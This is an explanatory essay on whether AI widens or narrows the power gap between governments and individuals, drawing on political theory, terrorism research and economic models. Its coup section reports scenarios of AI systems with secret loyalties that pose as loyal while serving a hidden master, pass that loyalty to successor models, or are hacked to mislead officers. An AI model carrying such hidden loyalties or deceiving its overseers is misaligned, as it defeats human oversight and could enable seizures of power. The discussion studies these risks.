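# Does AI widen or narrow the capability gap between states and individuals?

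## What the gap between states and individuals consists of

Governments can do things that private people cannot, such as collect taxes, keep registers of everyone who lives in a territory, run police forces and armies, and build roads and power grids. The capability gap is the difference between what a government can do and what a person or small group can do, and new technologies have changed it many times. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make both more capable. A person with a laptop can get help with programming or chemistry that once required hiring specialists, and a government can search records and camera footage that would once have occupied thousands of clerks. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends partly on AI and partly on which capabilities are counted.

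### States, individuals and governability

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organisation that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within its territory. Some states hold that monopoly and still get little done, so political scientists also use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, a 2021 study by Hanson and Sigman that estimates state capacity for countries around the world, divides it into three parts: raising revenue, using force to keep order and defend borders, and running policy through competent officials and good records. The study leaves out how freely rulers can act without consulting anyone. A dictator who needs no one's approval may still be unable to collect taxes across the country.

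States differ greatly in capacity. Tax revenue, a common proxy for overall state capacity, ranges from close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe to under 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022). The gap between the state and the same hacker or smuggler is therefore much wider in some countries than in others.

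"Individual" covers a person or small group acting without a state's resources or authority, such as a lone hacker, an activist, or a small criminal gang or militant cell. Governability is a property of a whole society, which is governable if it can make binding rules, enforce them, and hold those who enforce them to account. *The Secular Decline of the American State* (2025), by the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman, quotes James Madison's argument in the *Federalist Papers* that a government must first be able to control the people it governs, and that something must then oblige it to control itself. Governability can fail because individuals become too strong to police or because the government becomes too strong to check.

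### What AI adds

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Both use compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

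Frontier models are among the most capable models at a given time. Many of their developers keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, where the developers can watch for misuse and cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and its developer has no practical way to withdraw it.

Compute affects the gap both when a model is trained and when it is run. Training a frontier model takes more chips than most governments and almost all individuals could buy. Running one copy takes far fewer, but a model can solve harder problems with more compute at inference, so the same downloaded model is more useful to whoever owns more chips. Companies, rather than states or individuals, own most of the chips and leading models, so AI's effect on the gap also depends on whom those companies side with.

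### Four abilities

"Capability" covers four abilities that can change independently. The first is the ability to harm people, destroy property or disable systems. The second is the ability to resist or evade, which means continuing to do something that a stronger party wants to stop, such as hiding a message, dodging a tax or holding a street. The third is the ability to monitor. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and they make society measurable through tools ranging from birth registers to financial reporting. The political scientist James C. Scott called the result "legibility". The fourth is the ability to organise production by getting many people to work on one task, as a firm or a public health service does.

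A technology can change one of these without changing another. Encryption made private messages much harder to read, which helped people evade monitoring, but it didn't make anyone better at running a hospital. AI could plausibly affect all four. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect advanced AI to let governments monitor people in far finer detail. They also expect it to let new organisations coordinate hundreds or thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and perhaps outcompete traditional hierarchies.

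The ability to cause harm and the ability to produce are especially likely to diverge, because breaking things is easier than building them. Sitaraman makes this point about government agencies, where a minister can dismiss experts in a week and need years to replace them. Similarly, an individual may gain the means to knock out a power grid long before gaining the means to run one. For a state that has to keep the grid running, being better at running it does little to offset that threat.

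### Three ways to measure the gap

Even for a single ability, the answer can depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a state starts with 1,000 units of some capability and an individual with 1. AI then multiplies the state's capability by 5 and the individual's by 20, leaving them with 5,000 and 20. The gap has narrowed as a ratio, from 1,000 to 250, but widened as a difference, from 999 units to 4,980.

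The two measures disagree across a wide range of gains. With these starting points and a fivefold gain for the state, the ratio falls once the individual's gain exceeds 5, but the difference falls only once that gain exceeds 4,001. Between those figures, people can truthfully report either that AI is narrowing the gap or that it is widening it, depending on which measure they use.

Which measure is better depends on how capability turns into results. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares two formulas for a side's chance of winning a contest, or its share of the prize. In the simplest ratio version, the individual's chance is I / (I + S), where I is the individual's effort and S is the state's. In the difference version, it is 1 / (1 + e^(k(S − I))), where k sets how much each unit of advantage counts. With the numbers from the example,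 the individual's chance rises from about 0.1% to 0.4% under the ratio formula, but falls from 27% to under 1% under the difference formula with k arbitrarily set to 0.001.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield, where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form suited contests with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions, a side that commits nothing still keeps something, because finding and seizing every prize takes the winner effort. These modelling choices rest more on general military experience than on measurement, but they help in deciding which measure to look at.

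The third measure is the time lag between a state acquiring an ability and an individual acquiring it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes the frontier, which costs more to reach every year, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Bullock and colleagues estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a set level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. Published estimates of the current lag range from a "few months" at most, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, to "less than a year" for open-weight models, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

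The capability gap can grow even if the time lag stays the same. If the best available capability doubles every year and individuals are always a year behind, the ratio between the two stays at 2, but the difference doubles every year. If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, the same one-year lag produces a ratio of 10.

For deterrence, the ratio is usually the most useful of the three. A weaker party deters a stronger one if it can do damage that outweighs what the stronger one hopes to gain. In the example, the individual's power to retaliate rises from 1/1000 to 1/250 of the state's strength, which may still be too little to deter anyone. But if the individual had a weapon that could kill a city's population, the state's larger arsenal would hardly matter.

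Crime depends more on the lag, because criminals usually look for victims who have not yet put up a defence rather than fight the state. Toner calls the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. If the buffer lasts one year and hospitals need three to secure their computers, criminals have two years in which to attack them, however large the state's advantage is.

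Repression depends mostly on the difference, at least when a government targets its opponents one at a time. A dissident in hiding survives because the police lack information and have other work to do. Surplus capacity, such as more analysts and more hours of footage searched, weakens that protection. If people can pool their strength, the ratio also matters, because it is the number of people needed to match the state. In the example, that number falls from 1,000 to 250. But those people would first have to find each other and act together, which a government with 4,980 units to spare is well placed to prevent.

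The advantage can also shift between two sides when their capabilities grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment by both sides favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. An article in War on the Rocks explains that when both sides get better at finding software flaws, the attacker at first finds more that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds them all and leaves none to exploit.

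### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell's short newspaper essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, is the best-known argument that technology sets the balance between state and individual. Orwell complained that people were discussing the bomb without asking the most urgent question, how hard it was to make. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" so long as nobody has an answer to it.

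Orwell thought the American and French revolutions succeeded because of the flintlock musket, which was effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance had favoured the state. He counted five countries that could wage large-scale war in 1939 and three in 1945. He thought the atomic bomb would probably complete this shift, as two or three super-states would avoid using it on each other and would use it to threaten people "who are unable to retaliate".

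AI doesn't fit this rule neatly, because training a frontier model is very expensive but copying an open-weight one costs almost nothing. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025) that the language model behind ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in 2022. By 2025 he was less sure, because more developers could build such models and smaller versions could do useful work on a personal computer.

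Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and he was writing about weapons, so it applies mainly to harming and resisting. Printing is an example of a technology that also changed how people monitor and organise. It broke the medieval Catholic Church's near-monopoly on publishing and interpreting texts, and Stanley offers it as a model of what AI might do for individuals. Bullock and colleagues note that printing also made administrative record-keeping easier, at a time when merchants wanted someone to enforce property rights and contracts. This helped make more centralised government possible, which in turn created the conditions for constitutional limits on rulers. A cheap technology therefore helped both critics of authority and government administrators, and its effects took centuries to develop.

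Design can also reverse which side a technology favors. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can build copiers whose printouts carry a hidden mark identifying the machine, as Stanley notes. Such a copier is just as cheap but much less useful to a dissident.

### The narrow corridor

Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have led to barbarism, or else to the end of the police state. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a theory of when weakening the state frees people and when it only exposes them to each other. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to protect people from violence and a society strong enough to keep that state in check. Acemoglu told MIT News in *The permanent struggle for liberty* that a society that is too weak ends up under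 despotism, while one that is too strong leaves the state unable to protect its citizens. Communities without a state may still keep the peace, but through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". The corridor lies between these conditions, and in it state and society each keep growing stronger to keep up with the other.

Acemoglu and Robinson later turned the idea into a mathematical model. An elite that controls the state and a society that can act collectively each hold a stock of capacity, which decays unless they invest in it. When they clash, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two stocks. Extra capacity is therefore worth most when the sides are level, since it may decide the result, and worth little when one side is far ahead. Building up from a low base also costs more. Three stable outcomes follow:

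- If society starts well ahead, the elite gives up investing and state capacity falls to nothing. This is the weak state.
- If the elite starts well ahead, society's capacity falls to nothing instead. The despotic state that results stops short of its full potential, because it has no rival to spur it on.
- If the two start close together, both keep investing until they reach the maximum, in what the model calls an inclusive state.

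In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the state that becomes most capable in the long run is the one that faces a strong society. They illustrate the model's three paths with Prussia (despotic), Switzerland (inclusive) and Montenegro (weak), which were similar enough around 1600 that small differences in the initial strength of the state could plausibly explain what followed. Three chosen cases cannot establish a general law, but the model implies that the same change can affect countries differently. Something that strengthens the state could lift a weak state into the corridor, where state and society are balanced, or tip a balanced country into despotism. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could push countries out of the corridor in either direction, towards despotism or towards a weak state.

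"Society" in this theory means people who can organise, through parties, unions, protests or the courts, and make demands that a government has to answer, rather than individuals acting alone. Its capacity grows when, for example, a tool helps tenants form an association. If a tool helps one person extort a hospital, it narrows the gap between that person and the state, but it doesn't help the tenants hold their government to account, and it may make them more willing to let the government watch everyone.

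## The case that AI narrows the gap

Much of what a government or large company can do, and a private person can't, comes from having specialists on the payroll. A ministry employs lawyers, engineers, chemists and translators, while someone acting alone is usually expert in one thing at most. People who think AI narrows the capability gap start from this difference. Their argument has four premises:

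1. Expertise was the scarce input, and organisations held most of it because they could afford to hire experts and make them work together.
2. AI models sell something close to that expertise to anyone, cheaply or for nothing.
3. Individuals can use a new model the day it comes out, whereas organisations, and governments above all, first go through procurement, legal review and retraining.
4. Someone who wants to do harm needs to succeed only once, while a government has to protect everyone all the time.

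If these premises hold, AI multiplies the abilities of individuals by more than those of states, especially the ability to cause harm. The ratio between the two would shrink, though the absolute difference could still grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of the fourth premise, in which an invention would let almost anyone devastate civilisation.

### Individuals before institutions

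Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, argued in the 2025 essay *Power to the people* that language models had reversed the usual path of a new technology. Electricity, computers, flight and GPS started with governments or militaries, then spread to companies and finally to ordinary people. ChatGPT went to ordinary people first. It had 400 million weekly users when Karpathy wrote, and Bill Gates had no better version than anyone else.

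Karpathy gave three reasons why organisations had gained less. Language models at the time could answer questions on almost every subject, but their answers were shallow and sometimes wrong. A firm that employed lawyers and programmers got a little faster at work it could already do, whereas a person with no legal or programming skills could now make sense of a contract or build an app. Organisations also have harder problems, involving old software, security rules and legal liability, and an employee who passes on one answer that a model made up may lose their job. Finally, large organisations change slowly, because staff need retraining and departments compete for control.

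Models have become much more reliable since then. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's view that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and have worked since. An agent that can finish a long job lets one person do far more, but a cautious ministry can use it too.

Karpathy attached a condition to his argument: "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change". Large organisations could then buy more intelligence than individuals can. He thought that bigger models, longer computation on each question and running many copies at once pushed in that direction, while distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) pushed the other way. Money already buys some advantage through extra compute at inference.

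### Why governments might fail or harden

Individuals' head start with AI would matter little if governments later caught up and kept their powers. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part series by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that many governments won't manage both.

Hammond begins by imagining that everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Someone might spot a friend's tumour early, but homes and locker rooms would no longer be private. Society could change its norms to accept this, adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls, or create a state that inspects everyone's glasses. Hammond rules out voluntary restraint because each person gains from wearing the glasses whatever others do, even if everyone would prefer a world without them.

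Hammond thinks AI is close to being those glasses. Software can recognise people by their walk, work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys, and map the bodies in a room from disturbances in its WiFi signal. Governments created legibility, in Scott's sense, in order to rule, but in Hammond's account AI makes people legible to everyone, including employers and voyeurs.

Only a few people need to misuse such tools to affect everyone. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and every air passenger has faced tighter security since. Hammond calls this "minority rule", the writer Nassim Taleb's term, and compares it to banning peanuts in shared spaces because of an allergy that fewer than 2% of Americans have. He thinks the response to the attacks was excessive, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year.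 But he still expects many more shared spaces to end up operating like airports.

The rest of Hammond's argument concerns the size of governments. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because of transaction costs. A company hires staff when finding, bargaining with and checking on outside contractors would cost more. Hammond applies this idea to states, which build roads and tax pollution partly because millions of people can't negotiate such things among themselves. If AI lowers the cost of searching, bargaining and monitoring, private parties can do more without a government. Hammond gives ride-hailing as a small-scale example. He writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control over the market moved from a public commission to competing companies with their own rating systems.

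Hammond acknowledges that cheaper monitoring can also enlarge the state. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. He still expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt it faster and face fewer constitutional limits. An American suspect can refuse a lie-detector test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly run a recording of a worker's face through lie-detection software.

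Hammond's historical model is the printing press. Printed output rose sharply in seventeenth-century England, and Parliament's control of the press nearly collapsed in 1643. Puritans and other dissenters could find each other and organise against the Church while Parliament was fighting the Crown, and the conflict ended in the execution of the king. But Hammond also says printing helped consolidate the modern nation-state. His analogy therefore implies that individuals could gain on the state for a time and the state could still end up stronger.

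In the last part of the series, Hammond imagines the United States up to 2045 on what he calls the "techno-feudalist" path, in which the government barely changes. By the mid-2030s, three people with teams of AI agents can create a multi-billion-dollar company. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, regulators lose track of the economy, and AI accountants make tax affairs so complicated that audits collapse. People turn to private arbitration, private schools and neighbourhood camera networks. By 2040, some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations, and some corporations are as powerful as today's states.

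In other countries, Hammond expects rulers who see AI as a threat to their sovereignty to feel tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". He points to draft Chinese rules from 2023 that required chatbot users to verify their identity. He wants democracies to avoid both outcomes by adopting AI themselves and giving up the functions it makes obsolete.

The scenario comes without probabilities, and most of its winners are companies and gated communities. A neighbourhood association with its own drones takes over part of the city's role, but a resident who can't afford to live there is no closer in capability to either the association or the city.

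### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Evidence about earlier technologies comes mainly from the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin. Her book *Power to the people* (2020), which shares its title with Karpathy's essay, examines how terrorists and insurgents have chosen their weapons over the past two centuries. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* she distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Nuclear weapons and radar belonged to a closed revolution, in which high costs, technical difficulty and secrecy let governments decide who got them. In an open revolution people can buy a technology, alter it and find new uses for it. Cronin argues that digital tools now let small groups mobilise people for violence, strike at a distance and make complex systems work together, all of which used to require a national army.

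*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) reviews Cronin's two main cases, dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Alfred Nobel made dynamite for industry, and armies found it too unstable for long-range artillery. Railways and mines wanted it, governments hesitated to regulate it, and rival manufacturers helped bring the number of varieties to as many as 125. Anarchists and nationalists then used it in the first wave of modern terrorism. The Soviet Union kept the AK-47 secret at first, then supplied it to allies, and other countries copied it. Rebels defeated state forces 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin doesn't attribute the whole rise to the rifle. Decolonisation and superpower aid to insurgents took place in the same decades, so the figures can't isolate the rifle's effect.

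Cronin uses such cases to identify the features that attract violent groups to a technology, such as being cheap, simple, easy to hide and sold in shops. Broekaert and Clarke apply her theory to the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, who had scouted the area with smart glasses. Her list is plausible, but nobody has tested it empirically, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

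Reviewer Deborah Avant objected that Cronin's theory neglects how the same technologies help abusive governments. Cronin replied that her book discusses such abuses but assessing states was not its main purpose. Her reply defends the book's scope, but the abstract also contains a claim that "relative capacity" has shifted, which would need evidence about both sides. Dynamite gave anarchists a new power to kill, but it did not help them bring down the American government, which responded to a series of bombings in 1919 with mass arrests of immigrants.

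Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer, notes that Nobel could not tell who used his dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch. An AI model used over the internet resembles the drone in this respect, while an open-weight model running on someone's own computer is more like dynamite.

### Those who welcome the shift

Cronin and Hammond want democracies to act before this goes too far. James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, looked forward to the change. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), they predicted that microprocessors would "subvert and destroy" the nation-state. States depend on taxing wealth that they can threaten to seize. Encryption would hide that wealth online, and people who could earn a living anywhere would leave countries that taxed them too heavily,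 so governments would have to compete for residents.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected that governments would lose 50 to 70% of their capacity to tax, and that an untaxed online economy would have many millions of participants by 2025. They also expected more crime, because computers let smaller groups use violence effectively. They counted this among the costs of a change they otherwise celebrated.

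The tax collapse predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* didn't happen. Most online business remains at what the book called an intermediate stage, in which merchants sell over the internet but use national currencies and pay tax on their profits. In a 2020 preface, the investor Peter Thiel conceded that the book had missed the rise of China, whose government had crushed Hong Kong, the kind of jurisdiction its authors expected to flourish. He also contrasted AI with encryption: "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." His reason was that AI might allow a government to run an entire economy from the centre.

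Advocates of open-weight models want people to have models that nobody can withdraw, as a check on any government or company that tries to monopolise AI. Their argument doesn't depend on the state weakening. Hammond accepts it, but warns that if the means of attack spread faster than defences, the result could be the surveillance state these advocates most fear.

The economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a milder version of this case in the more hopeful of two scenarios in *AI and democracy*. Cheap, fairly equal access to knowledge would let citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements. This would strengthen society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense.

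### Where expertise is not the bottleneck

Cheap expertise narrows the gap only where a lack of expertise was holding people back. Suppose a project's scarcest input limits its output, so that output = min(E, L, M), where E is expertise, L is labour, and M is money and materials. Someone with E = 1, L = 5 and M = 10 produces 1. If AI raises E to 100, output rises only to 5, because labour now sets the limit. Someone who started with L = 1 would gain nothing. In practice, people can often substitute one input for another, so the limits are less strict than in this formula.

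Terrorism shows how much the other inputs matter. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, reports that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Many plots fail because the attackers panic, lack practice or get the logistics wrong. Attackers can already get AI easily, since one website alone offered 368,944 text-generation models for download in May 2026. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. CSIS expects more cases like this, in which low-level attackers become modestly more competent, but does not expect a large rise in sophisticated attacks.

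The West Point article likewise finds that AI speeds up propaganda and research but finds little evidence that it gives terrorists new capabilities. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. These assessments rest mostly on what terrorists have done so far, which is weaker evidence of what they could do with AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone.

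The proponents' reply on manpower also rests on agents. Agents do work as well as give advice, so they add to both L and E. If agents raised L to 50 in the example, output would reach 10 before money and materials became the limit. Law and colleagues mention an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argues that a lone extremist could now use agents to do such work. The West Point article casts doubt on whether anyone can automate radicalisation, which usually depends on personal relationships. War on the Rocks notes that terrorists, lacking accurate long-range weapons, have also relied on people willing to die. Cheap guided drones would reduce the need for such people.

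AI can also help terrorist groups raise money, mainly through fraud. CSIS expects convincing fake charities and phishing messages to bring in funds, although these groups tend to be worse at fraud than professional criminals.

Territory and legal authority are harder to replace. An individual can ask a model to draft a tax code but can't compel anyone to pay the tax. Proponents can answer that individuals can weaken a city's government without being able to govern the city themselves. In Hammond's scenario, courts and tax offices fail because they can't keep up with the volume of AI-generated work. This assumes that they don't use AI to process the work as fast as it arrives.

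Such a failure would reduce state capacity without giving individuals the abilities the state lost. Hammond expects private arbitrators and security firms to take over, but arbitrators usually rely on state courts to make the loser pay. A private city that enforced its own judgments would need an armed force, and its residents would then live under another government.

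## The case that AI widens the gap

Every government needs people to carry out its orders. A king who wants to jail a critic needs someone to make the arrest, someone to keep the file and someone whose taxes pay for the prison. People who think AI widens the capability gap argue that ordinary people have had power over rulers mainly because rulers needed their work, and that AI could do that work instead.

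### What cooperation buys

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can each refuse in a different way.

| Group | What rulers get | What refusal does | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force against enemies and opponents | Lets protests succeed and coups fail | Patrol, arrest, guard and fight, which takes machines as well as software |
| Officials | Decisions on individual cases, records, reports | Stalls orders or leaks them | Read files, apply rules and report accurately |
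| Workers and taxpayers | Goods and revenue | Stops production or empties the treasury | Produce income that the state can collect from a few companies |

Refusal can work without weapons, because a soldier who won't fire takes away part of the state's own strength. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, found little correlation across countries between gun ownership and democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

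Rulers have often made concessions to win cooperation. From the late eighteenth century, European states replaced mercenaries with conscripts. To make people willing to fight, elites provided public services, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity, according to a paper by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017).

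AI could weaken this hold without replacing everyone. Suppose a ruler needs a share c of the country's armed strength to win, while the rest stays out of the fight, and obedient machines supply a share m of the total. The ruler then needs only (c − m) / (1 − m) of the human forces. If c is 30%, the ruler needs 30% of the soldiers when there are no machines, 12.5% when machines supply a fifth of the total strength, and none when they supply 30%. The formula assumes that soldiers and machines are interchangeable, which they aren't, but the hold could still fail well before an army is fully automated.

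### Mass armies and equality

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the classic case for the military side of the argument in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He thought armies shaped societies mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence" (quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005). Fighters can demand a share of wealth and rights when war requires many of them, but if a few specialists are enough, those specialists or whoever pays them take more.

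*The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) defines Andreski's key quantity, the military participation ratio, as the number of warriors divided by the number of peasants. In its model, costlier weapons and training make each warrior's child more expensive to raise, so warrior families need higher incomes to replace themselves. This leaves fewer warriors, each with a larger advantage over the peasants. The model assumes that population growth cancels any gain in living standards, so it doesn't apply directly to modern economies. But an automated army would move Andreski's ratio towards zero without losing strength.

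Technology has changed the capability gap between states and individuals before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, while weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made them less desirable in the late twentieth. The historian Walter Scheidel told the New Statesman (2017) that mass armies, along with fear of communist revolution, had helped extend political and economic rights.

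The link between military service and rights is weaker than Andreski's theory suggests. Conscription made governments more likely to give more men the vote, but only during wars, and it had no clear connection with other democratic reforms. The sociologist Yagil Levy adds that some groups are better able than others to turn military service into rights at home.

Democracy spread widely in the late twentieth century, just as mass armies were going out of use, which is harder for the theory to explain. Perhaps rulers came to depend on taxpayers instead. *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) describes the political scientist Jonathan Caverly's argument that expensive equipment reduces the need for soldiers and shifts the burden of war to those who pay for it. If so, losing the mass army did limited damage to democracy because taxpayers could still refuse to pay.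 AI might remove that check as well.

### Revenue without taxpayers

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) asks whether democracy will last. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites accepted elections. In their theory, landowners had much to fear from poor voters, because land is easy to divide and impossible to move. Factory owners had less to fear, because they could threaten to build elsewhere and the schools that voters wanted also gave them better workers. Resisting reform was also riskier for industrial elites, since urban crowds, strikes and conscripts could do them serious damage.

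Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse these incentives. Strikes and draft resistance would become useless, and machines might put down protests. Many people would live on welfare while others lived on investments, so voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and elites would get nothing in return for it. Garfinkel put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist then. He cites trends that lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including ancient Greek democracy and European witch-hunting, but he doesn't count how many trends of that age survived, so his estimate rests largely on judgement.

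Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Countries that live off oil or minerals need productive citizens less, and many neglect them. Economists call the poor record of such countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices, and its oil will eventually run out.

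Oil states have turned out very differently, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

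Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers set welfare policy according to the threats they face. An oil-rich ruler who fears the population may buy it off with welfare. The economic argument therefore depends on the military one. AI revenue alone could produce a state like Oman, where people have little say in government but have good clinics. A selfish ruler would have no reason to pay for the clinics only if AI also removed the danger of revolt.

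Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so a high share is a warning sign, not proof, that citizens have lost control.

As one remedy, *Position* (2026) calls for taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The tax could pay for public services, but it would also give governments the kind of income that makes them independent of their citizens, so its effect would depend on who controlled the money.

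### How a small group could take over

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument from neglect to seizure of power. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and that can run robots that replace soldiers. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies.

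The report's first risk factor is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly answer to one leader. An army that fears war might hurry to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots could follow an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. In a civilian ministry, loyal AI could replace officials who might delay an order or report it to the press.

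Systems with secret loyalties would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors until one ended up in military equipment. Forethought acknowledged that the deceptive models of early 2025 were easy to expose and that hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult. It expected secret loyalties to become easier to insert and harder to detect once AI did most AI research and outside auditors had worse tools than the company they were checking.

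The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If only a few people have the best hacking or weapons-design systems, they might take over military robots that others control, or build a private drone force in automated factories. Exclusive access would also make it easier to plant secret loyalties. Rival groups with comparable AI could keep each other in check, so this part of the argument depends on one project having a large lead, or on its leaders keeping its best systems to themselves.

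A coup can succeed without control of the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions, because other units didn't intervene. Research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) treats coups as coordination problems, in which units comply partly because they expect others to. In one Forethought scenario, which requires no robots, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use and use it to tell them all that the coup has already won.

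These scenarios are thought experiments, and nobody has carried out such a coup. Forethought also suggests that the winners could stay in power indefinitely, because AI workers would make strikes useless and even allies would be replaceable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting permanence has to explain why the means of correction fail. The cooperation argument offers an explanation, but it holds only if machines can both protect the rulers and keep the economy running.

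### Why closed systems might gain

In his 2018 essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that the technology that once favoured democracy was changing. He reasoned that Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run the economy well, and that democracies did better by spreading decisions across many people and firms. But AI can process huge amounts of information centrally, and it often learns better from data held in one place, so a government that ignores privacy might turn centralisation into an advantage. Harari also expected many people to become economically irrelevant, which he thought would be harder to fight than exploitation, because exploited workers can strike.

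More processing power would solve only part of the Soviet planning problem. Factory managers lied to the planners because they faced punishment for missing targets, and an AI model trained on their reports would learn from false data. Sensors and payment records could expose some of the lies, but people would still withhold some bad news from a ruler who punishes it.

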